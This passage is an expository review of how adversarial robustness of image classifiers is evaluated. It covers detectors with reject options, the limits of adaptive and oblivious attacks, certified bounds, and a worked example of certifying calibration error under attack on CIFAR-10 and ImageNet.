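For the detector by Raghuram and others, the classifier got 5% of clean images wrong, and the detector missed up to 19% of attacks and rejected up to 20% of clean images. Even if these errors never overlap, at least 56% of images have none of them. The detector's designers had tested it against an adaptive attack, but most of the other designers had used only fixed attacks.

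Although this comparison can give reason to doubt a detector, it can't show that one is robust. *The Odds are Odd* looks plausible in the last row, but the attack by Tramèr's group had already cut its detection rate to zero.

Conversely, one can turn a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. However, the detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust.

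Existing certified defences fit this pattern closely. A certified classifier had a proven robust accuracy of 39% at a budget of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When each budget was doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. With the methods available then, adding a reject option allowed about twice the budget at similar accuracy. The same theorem covers pipelines with selective prediction, so a claim that an uncertainty threshold gains much more than this deserves extra scrutiny.

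### Objections to adaptive attacks

Results from adaptive attacks are hard to compare. If one attack shows that defence A has at most 50% robust accuracy and another shows that B has at most 40%, A may still be the weaker defence, because its evaluator may have been less skilled. RobustBench adds that adaptive evaluations take a lot of time and by definition can't be standardized.

Ordinary attacks have a milder version of this problem. *AttackBench* (2024) found that papers typically show a new attack beating older ones under unequal conditions. It gives every attack the same number of forward and backward passes and measures how close each comes to the best result that any of them found. It then averages this score over a varied set of models (*Evaluating the Evaluators*, 2025). Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) also warn that public software libraries often rewrite attacks without checking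 them against the original code, which introduces bugs. A benchmark like this helps an evaluator choose a good optimizer, but it can't show whether the objective fits a new pipeline.

More seriously, an attack may fail because the attacker lacks skill. Tramèr's group needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences, so the designers already had the tools to break them but didn't use them well enough. In 2020 the group argued that adaptive attacks can't be automated, but Carlini and colleagues have since shown that AI agents can break some defences on their own.

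Motivation also matters, because the people who test a defence are usually the ones who built it, and a strong attack would spoil their result. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* puts more emphasis on self-deception. After working hard on a defence and watching the basic attacks fail, its designers can easily conclude that it works. According to the paper, they should then act as attackers and try as hard as they can to break it.

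Outside tests would help, but in 2019 there was only one re-evaluation for every ten papers proposing defences, by the paper's count. Re-evaluations are rare partly because they take so much work. When Athalye's group attacked the 2018 defences, rebuilding them took five times as long as evaluating them. Releasing a defence's code and trained model removes most of that work.

These are good reasons to discount a failed adaptive attack, especially one by a defence's own designers, but they don't make an oblivious attack more informative. Anyone can run the same oblivious attack on every defence, but the results would mostly show how well the defences resist an attacker who knows nothing about them.

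### Certified bounds

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change a particular result. The share of images with a certified correct label is therefore a lower limit on robust accuracy, and it holds even against attacks not yet invented. If 40% of images have a certified correct label and attacks fool the model on 45%, its robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%.

Certified robustness is often far lower than attacks suggest, particularly for networks that weren't trained for certification. The proofs also apply only to the images the evaluator checked and to one way of measuring changes to them, so certifying a model on 1,000 test photographs doesn't prove that it is robust on a new one.

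A model's confidence can be misleading even when its label is certified. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) attacked an ordinary ResNet50 on ImageNet without changing any of its predicted labels. At a perturbation size of 2/255, the model's expected calibration error rose from 3.70% to 47.23%. The strongest such attack on an adversarially trained version raised the error from 9.03% to 13.54%.

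To limit this damage, they start from images whose labels an attack provably can't change, and from proven lower and upper limits on the confidence for each. The easier measure to certify is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and 1 for a correct prediction, or 0 for a wrong one. The worst case puts every correct prediction at its lower limit and every wrong one at its upper limit. Take one correct prediction with confidence 0.9 and limits of 0.7 and 0.95, and one wrong prediction with confidence 0.6 and limits of 0.4 and 0.8. The score before the attack is

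(0.1² + 0.6²) / 2 = 0.185

and no attack within the budget can raise it above

(0.3² + 0.8²) / 2 = 0.365

The worst case for calibration error is harder to find, because errors within a confidence group can cancel. Suppose a correct and a wrong prediction both have a confidence of 0.50 and fall in the same group. Half of the group is correct, so the calibration error is zero. If an attack lowers the wrong prediction's confidence to 0.49 and this moves it into the next group, the error rises to 0.495. A search for the worst case therefore has to choose a group for every prediction as well as a confidence.

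Emde and colleagues use a numerical solver for this, but it may miss the worst arrangement, so the result is only an approximate bound. The table gives the largest calibration error the solver found for CIFAR-10 models whose certified accuracy was close to the best at each L2 radius. Two of the training methods add attacks on calibration, one through the Brier score and the other through the calibration error itself.

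| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary adversarial training | Training on Brier attacks | Training on calibration-error attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.90% | 9.97% | 10.06% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.83% | 27.07% | 27.22% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.30% | 41.32% | 42.16% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.36% | 52.13% | 47.08% |

Training on calibration attacks helped mainly at the larger radii. Even there the limits are loose, since at a radius of 0.50 the best model's confidence could still be off by an average of 41 percentage points. The gains on ImageNet were only one or two points.

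The method covers only images whose label an attack can't change, so it limits attacks on the uncertainty estimate but not joint attacks. A guarantee against joint attacks has to cover the label and the decision to reject together, as the certified detector in Tramèr's comparison did for 37% of CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of up to 8/255.
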